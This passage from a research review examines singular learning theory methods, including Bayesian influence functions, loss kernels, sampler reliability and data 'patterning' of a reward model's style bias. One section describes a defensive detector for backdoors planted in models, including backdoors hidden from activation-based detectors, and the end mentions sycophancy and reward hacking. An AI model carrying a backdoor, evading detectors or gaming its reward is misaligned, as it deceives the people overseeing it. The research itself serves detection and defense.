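The BIF's clearest advantage is speed on large models. EK-FAC must first fit its approximation of the Hessian, and part of that computation grows with the cube of a layer's width. The BIF skips this step and requires only the losses on the training examples and queries at each sampled setting of the weights. Kreer and colleagues measured the influence of 400 text sequences on 18 queries in the Pythia models, and the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest ones.

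The BIF's speed advantage over EK-FAC shrinks as the number of queries grows, because EK-FAC can reuse its fitted Hessian. Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so nobody checked whether the BIF's faster results were accurate. The only retraining test on a language model was on Pythia-14M, where the BIF did worse.

The BIF can also measure the influence of every training token on every query token at once, which would be impractical with EK-FAC. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between the losses on "She" and its French translation "elle", on "3" and "three", and on "objectives" and related words such as "goals". These easily interpreted links suggest that the model handles the paired tokens with some of the same weights. They are not evidence that a particular "elle" in the training data taught the model to predict "She", because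 the covariance of two losses is the same whichever is treated as the training example.

### Influence that changes during training

The two methods disagreed on whether training images of oranges helped the model classify a photograph of a lemon. They helped according to the BIF but did harm according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail, because oranges help a classifier recognise fruit but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange.

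Lee and colleagues, who include two Timaeus researchers, argue that an example's influence can change in this way as training proceeds. Their argument starts from a posterior divided between an old solution and a new one. In addition to the covariance within each solution, the two losses then vary together because both change when the model switches solution. If the new solution has probability p, this adds

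p(1 − p) × (change in the example's average loss) × (change in the query's average loss)

If the new solution lowers the example's loss by 2 and the query's by 3, the extra covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 6 = 0.285 when p is 0.05. It rises to 1.5 at p = 0.5, then falls again as the new solution takes over. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. Influence can also change sign if the covariance within the new solution differs enough from the covariance within the old one.

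Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of various plants and animals. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The example "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow" during the first stage and hindered it during the second. Influence peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction, and retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern. They also removed examples only during short periods of training. This had the largest effect when the period coincided with the peak in influence, which is good evidence that the timing has a causal effect in this network.

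They also report that influence in language models changes suddenly at known transitions for tokens such as delimiters and repeated sequences. The theory behind these changes has weaker support. The derivation assumes a posterior that covers both solutions, while the sampler stays near one checkpoint. In the small network, damped classical influence functions showed the same pattern when measured throughout training. The experiments therefore support measuring influence at many checkpoints more than they support using the Bayesian formula.

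### Shared losses as a sign of shared mechanisms

If a model's losses on two inputs depend on the same weights, disturbing those weights should change both losses. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses this idea to compare any two inputs, whether or not the model trained on them. The kernel is a table of the covariances between the losses on every pair of inputs, which amounts to the BIF with its sign reversed.

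According to the theory, two tasks that use entirely separate weights should have zero covariance. When Adam and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, covariances between the tasks clustered around zero, and those within each task were much larger. Divisions of zero, which all have the answer zero, formed a small third group. However, the researchers had given each task its own input vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms, and they did not know the model's internal workings well enough to confirm that the mechanisms were separate.

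They also computed the kernel for Inception-v1, a larger image classifier, using 10,000 photographs. The kernel's structure resembled WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings, with animals separated from objects and each divided into finer groups such as dogs, birds and musical instruments. The broad division appeared earlier in training than the finer groups, as in the network that learned about plants and animals.

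The most practical test so far comes from outside Timaeus. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger. All three work at the University of Melbourne, as do two of the BIF's developers, but none lists a Timaeus affiliation. Their detector measures how strongly the loss on a new input correlates with the losses on a small set of trusted inputs. A weak correlation suggests that the model is using an unusual mechanism.

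Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the detector had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it ranked triggered inputs as more suspicious than clean ones at least 98% of the time. It also worked on models that attackers had modified to hide the backdoor from detectors that examine internal activity. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' geometric explanation is that a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact has to use directions in which the loss on normal data is nearly flat. Their results support inferring shared mechanisms from correlated losses, at least when the mechanisms are as different as a backdoor and ordinary processing. They don't test attribution to training examples, since the detector never uses the training data.

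### How far to trust the sampler

The local learning coefficient, susceptibilities and the BIF all depend on SGLD to sample the local posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that the standard proofs that SGLD samples correctly do not apply even to deep linear networks, because the gradient of the loss grows too fast away from the minimum. So they built a benchmark to test samplers empirically. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates on deep linear networks with the lowest coefficient possible for each network, but the new benchmark uses solutions whose own coefficients are known exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland used it to test five samplers on networks of up to about 100 million parameters.

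Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range and more often ranked solutions correctly by complexity. It failed obviously when its step was too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. Kreer and colleagues also found that samplers like RMSProp-SGLD gave better results.

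The errors also varied with how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at more typical ones, where RMSProp-SGLD overestimated it. Using the same settings for two solutions therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if one is much more degenerate than the other. The benchmark also tests only an average loss. Susceptibilities and the BIF depend on covariances between particular losses, which a sampler could get wrong even when it gets the average right.

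The strength of the localising penalty is a separate problem because it helps define what the researcher is measuring. Kreer and colleagues used a penalty of 300 for the speed comparison, 7,000 for the links between tokens such as "She" and "elle", and 50,000 for the retraining test on Pythia-14M. They found that scores on CIFAR-10 were stable over a wide range of settings as long as the sampler's losses had settled, but scores on the language model were sensitive to the settings.

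Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows how the penalty affects estimates made partway through training, when the weights are usually still on a slope. The sampler drifts downhill and reaches losses lower than its starting loss, so the usual estimate of the learning coefficient can be negative, although the true coefficient cannot be. On a perfectly straight slope, doubling the radius that the penalty allows makes the estimate four times as negative. In Cai's small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the estimate averaged about −3,161 after one pass through the data.

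Cai instead estimates the coefficient from how much the loss varies between sampled weights, which doesn't require a starting loss. Measuring each loss on a small batch of data adds noise, so Cai measures it on several batches at the same weights and subtracts the variation between batches. In a one-weight test with a target of about 0.55, the estimate was 6.83 without the correction and 0.58 with it. In all five digit networks, the uncorrected measure fell between the 40th and 100th passes, while the corrected one rose. The BIF avoids this source of noise if the researcher records each example's exact loss, as Kreer and colleagues do.

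For these reasons, researchers outside Timaeus have been cautious about absolute values. In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that first memorise modular addition and later generalise. They kept the sampler settings fixed in every run and relied only on comparisons between estimates, so their results do not require the estimates to have the right scale. During training, the coefficient peaked, then fell as the networks began to generalise. Its final value rose in proportion to the network's width, as they had predicted mathematically.

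Researchers who keep the settings fixed can reasonably compare attention heads in one network, rank training examples for one query, or follow a trend between similar checkpoints. Values from studies with different settings aren't comparable, and even a ranking may depend on the penalty. Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss has curvature 12 in the first and none in the second. The query's loss has slope 2 in the first weight and 1 in the second. Example A has slope 3 in the first weight only, and example B has slope 1 in the second only. With a penalty of 6, A's influence is −6/18 = −0.33 and B's is −1/6 = −0.17, so A matters more. With a penalty of 1, A's influence is −6/13 = −0.46 and B's is −1, so B matters more.

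The practical safeguard is to repeat the measurement with several penalties and keep the conclusions that hold across them. Cai did this for the five digit networks at four localisation scales. The corrected measure fell early in training and rose later in 19 of the 20 cases, but the average size of the later rise varied from 5.5 to 101.

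## Whether one theory explains both data and mechanism: tests and objections

*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) treats susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions as one quantity with different observables. This quantity relates training data to behaviour when the observable is the loss on another example, and to mechanism when the observable is a component's excess loss.

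The algebra is sound, but it describes a posterior, and ordinary training doesn't compute one. To conclude that these measurements explain real networks in both ways, we need four further premises:

1. A network's internal structure affects its local posterior, so measuring the posterior reveals the structure.
2. Ordinary training tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours.
3. A calculation for tiny shifts in the data is still useful for the larger shifts that developers make.
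4. The structure measured this way determines how large models behave on new inputs.

Few critics have addressed this argument as a whole. Most criticism concerns whether the theory explains generalisation, which bears mainly on the last premise. The strongest evidence comes from patterning, in which researchers use susceptibilities to choose training data, retrain the network and check whether it changed as intended.

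### Choosing data to produce a structure

Arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each observable and a column for each training example. Changing the examples' weights by a small amount dh changes the observables' posterior averages by dμ = χ dh, leaving out a scaling factor. Wang and Murfet start from the change they want and solve for the data:

dh = χ† dμ

Here χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. If many reweightings would produce the desired change, it gives the one with the smallest sum of squared weight changes. Suppose an observable has a susceptibility of 3 to example A and −4 to example B, and we want to raise it by 1. Lowering B's weight by 0.25 would be enough. The pseudo-inverse instead raises A's weight by 0.12 and lowers B's by 0.16, which also raises the observable by 1 (0.36 + 0.64) but has a sum of squares of 0.04 rather than 0.0625. Some changes are impossible,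 since no reweighting can move an observable that none of the examples affects.

Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter transformer. The second principal component of the model's susceptibilities pairs the circuit with repeated text, so they followed the equation and changed the weight of the tokens at that end of the component. They trained four new models at each setting, multiplying the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. When the multiplier was 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. Doubling or quadrupling the loss made them form sooner. Models trained with the normal token weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with quadrupled weights often had three.

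This is causal evidence that the selected data produces the mechanism, and the researchers identified the heads with a standard test that does not use susceptibilities. However, anyone who already knew how induction heads work could have predicted that removing repeated sequences would prevent them from forming. Removing the selected tokens also had side effects, changing the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

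### Whether the posterior reflects internal structure

The induction experiment supports the first premise for one known circuit. Wang and Murfet also tried to change the "spacing fin", a group of space tokens that stood out in plots of the same model's susceptibilities. When they replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space, the fin lost its shape. When they turned about half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50 brackets, a similar fin of brackets formed. These experiments show that the measurements respond predictably to the data, but nobody has identified the computation behind either fin. The experiments also do not test the patterning equation, because Wang and Murfet chose both changes by hand.

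Vaintrob accepts results of this kind but disputes that singular learning theory (SLT) explains them. In Vaintrob's view, the susceptibility experiments of Baker and colleagues and a then-forthcoming Timaeus paper that generalised influence functions are not "properly SLT results", because they rely on standard links between thermodynamics, information theory and Bayesian learning and do not depend on the assumption that singularities dominate the posterior.

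The covariance formula supports this, since its derivation uses nothing about singularities. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) also note in *Patterning in Practice* that the Bayesian influence function is a neural-network version of a result Gustafson published in 1996. The link between data and mechanism therefore comes from Bayesian statistics in general. Supporters of singular learning theory can reply that the theory is Bayesian statistics without an assumption that neural networks violate, so an argument for either supports both.

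That reply works as a defense of the framework, but it makes the specifically singular part of the theory less important to the claim. Even so, Elliott and Murfet have used the singular part to prove that, under suitable sampling conditions, estimated susceptibilities converge to the true ones as the amount of data grows. It also predicts which of two equally accurate solutions the posterior will prefer.

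### Whether ordinary training follows the posterior

Exact Bayesian inference takes far too much computation for a neural network, so developers use gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights. Wang and Murfet call the match between the two methods "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". They tested it on small transformers that classify sequences of brackets by whether they are correctly nested, as in (()).

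The training data left out sequences such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because the nesting rule rejects them and the counting rule accepts them. Networks trained on the original data averaged 0.310 accuracy on these sequences, so most of them were counting.

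Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower learning coefficient, λ. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. Sequences that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end should raise it for nesting. Both rules reject these sequences, so adding them gives neither rule an advantage in accuracy. After Wang and Murfet added them, all 100 newly trained networks learned to count, and mean accuracy on the omitted sequences fell to 0.004. Measurements on 15 of the original networks were consistent with the explanation, since the new data raised λ substantially for networks that check nesting and hardly at all for those that count.

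This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training responds to the complexity the theory measures. It is not conclusive, because the added sequences could also affect gradient descent directly, for example by making the nesting rule harder to find early in training.

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, rejects much of what proponents say about the theory but accepts the premise that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. Some respondents were less sure. One argued that the difference between the two must matter, because networks that can learn a general method for modular addition sometimes memorise the answers instead. Skalse answered that the posterior also gives memorisation some probability, so the question is whether networks memorise more often than the posterior predicts.

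*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* raises a different objection, that the theory applies at minima of the loss but real training never gets close to one. Training on small batches also adds noise, which hides small differences between solutions. The post suggests that differences hidden by this noise act like exact degeneracies, so most of the theory's insights might still hold, and it urges researchers to study the noise directly. If so, the sampler's noise should match the training noise, so that the measurements reflect the differences that training noise doesn't hide.

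### When the change in the data is large

The bracket experiment also had a result that the theory had not predicted. Wang and Murfet built a second dataset with extra sequences meant to raise λ for networks that count. Instead, λ fell for both kinds of network, and fell much more for those that check nesting. Nesting therefore still became simpler relative to counting, and mean accuracy in another 100 networks rose from 0.310 to 0.497.

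This outcome fits the premise that training follows the posterior, because the free-energy argument depends only on the difference between the two coefficients. But it counts against the first-order calculation, which predicted the wrong direction of change for the counting networks. Wang and Murfet suggest that the shift in the data was too large for the calculation. The added sequences were also synthetic imitations of the ones they had measured, which might explain some of the error.

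*Patterning in Practice* makes a much larger change to a much larger model. It studies reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots to give the kind people prefer. Many reward models favour long or heavily formatted answers regardless of content. Wang and colleagues built a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and trained it on 74,508 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better.

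They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in Easy comparisons, the incorrect answer is in Hard comparisons, and the styles match in Normal comparisons. The observables were the model's average losses on these three groups. The target was a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. A second version divided each group into five subject areas, giving 15 observables. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

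| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, while the overall score stayed about level. The fall on Easy was intended, since a model that ignores style gets no help from it. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The 15-observable version kept more of the Easy score and slightly improved the overall one, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

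Wang and colleagues calculate that this intervention was well outside the range where the first-order theory applies. The predicted changes in the losses were about as large as the losses themselves. In the three-observable version, the equation also gave negative weights to 5.3% of the pairs, and the team swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs. They conclude that the theory gives only a direction for the change, and that its usefulness for a change this large is an empirical finding. This premise is weaker than the original, but it is enough for patterning if researchers tune the intervention's strength by trial and error, as this team did.

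### How much the reward model adds

The team used the same RM-Bench comparisons to define the target and to measure the result. Each pair's weight depends only on average losses over large groups of comparisons, so the method had little chance to fit individual test items. But some of the gain may be specific to the way RM-Bench varies style. RewardBench 2 uses different prompts, but the team consulted it when choosing the targets, so neither benchmark was fully held out.

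The closest competing method, SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders to find features related to formatting and suppresses them while the reward model runs. Its best result in the main configuration was a gain of 10.3 points on Hard and a loss of 5.5 on Easy, almost the same as patterning with 15 observables. With features found using RM-Bench samples, the best gain on Hard was 13.2 points. SteerRM was tested on different reward models from patterning, so the comparison is rough. SteerRM needs no retraining, whereas patterning took about 2,000 GPU-hours to measure the susceptibilities, plus a full retraining for each target. On this problem, patterning performed about as well as a method that needs less compute and has no connection to singular learning theory.

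Patterning's advantage is that each training pair has its own weight, so researchers can investigate what went wrong. With three observables, the model's accuracy fell by 44.1 points on Easy comparisons between answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. The equation had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the team reset these pairs' weights to 1 and retrained the model, the fall shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

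This is a useful test of data attribution, because retraining confirmed the explanation on a model with billions of parameters. But it tested a whole class of examples that the researchers already had reason to suspect, so it doesn't show that the scores for individual examples are accurate.

The weights also worked on other models without new measurements. They raised the Hard score by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and by 13.6 on the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Developers could therefore measure susceptibilities on a small model and use the results to train a larger one in the same family. The smaller gain on Llama suggests the weights depend on the model as well as the data.

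None of this tests the link to mechanisms. The observables were benchmark losses, so the susceptibilities were essentially Bayesian influence functions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be seen as a form of influence-based data selection. They argue that style bias reflects how the model computes its scores, but did not test this by measuring any attention head or circuit. The experiments in which patterning changed a known mechanism used a model about 3,000 times smaller.

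### Whether the theory explains generalisation

FAR.AI, which hosted Hoogland's talk on singular learning theory, summarised the theory as explaining why neural networks generalise, but Skalse disputes this. A large network can represent many functions that fit its training data, and most of them would do badly on new data, yet training usually finds one that does well. Proponents point out that the posterior favours solutions with a low λ. Skalse replies that a low λ need not mean a simple function, so the theorem cannot explain why networks generalise without further assumptions about the networks.

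Skalse's example is a 15-parameter model of polynomials. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on up to the constant term, which is a product of five. The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1). Skalse argues that the constant is simpler, but that x⁴ has the lower λ because more parameters can vary without changing the function.

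The example doesn't quite work as stated. Each of the polynomial's five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ whichever of the two functions is the true one, so λ is 5/2 in both cases and only the extra logarithmic factor favours x⁴. The general point still holds, because Lau and colleagues' blend of a lookup table and the identity function gives the less natural function a lower λ. Murfet agreed in the replies that such models exist.

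Murfet then separated two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, which Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data, which Murfet conceded the theory does not yet explain. Skalse said this was exactly the criticism, but agreed that a low λ probably goes with simplicity in real neural networks and that the theory may help to explain sudden changes during training.

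Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, defended the theory on different grounds. Skalse had claimed that it leaves out how parameters map to functions, but λ depends on that mapping. The theory also shows that the average error of Bayesian prediction on new data approaches λ/n as the number of examples n grows. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, λ/n would be 0.005. Foré acknowledged that most deep learning researchers are interested instead in networks trained by gradient descent on limited data.

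That formula also assumes that new data comes from the same distribution as the training data. The bracket experiment is direct evidence about cases where it doesn't, because patterning changed how the networks treated a kind of sequence missing from their training data. But the researchers knew both rules in advance and had networks that followed each one. In a large model, they would first have to find the competing solutions.

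The founders of Resolution concede that the theory might supply "the knobs" for training "but not the settings for those knobs". In the reward-model experiment, people had to choose a target before susceptibilities could be used to turn it into weights for tens of thousands of pairs. They also had a benchmark that already measured style bias. Wang and colleagues expect targets for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or reward hacking (gaming the score) to be harder to specify, because both are more entangled with signs of genuine quality.
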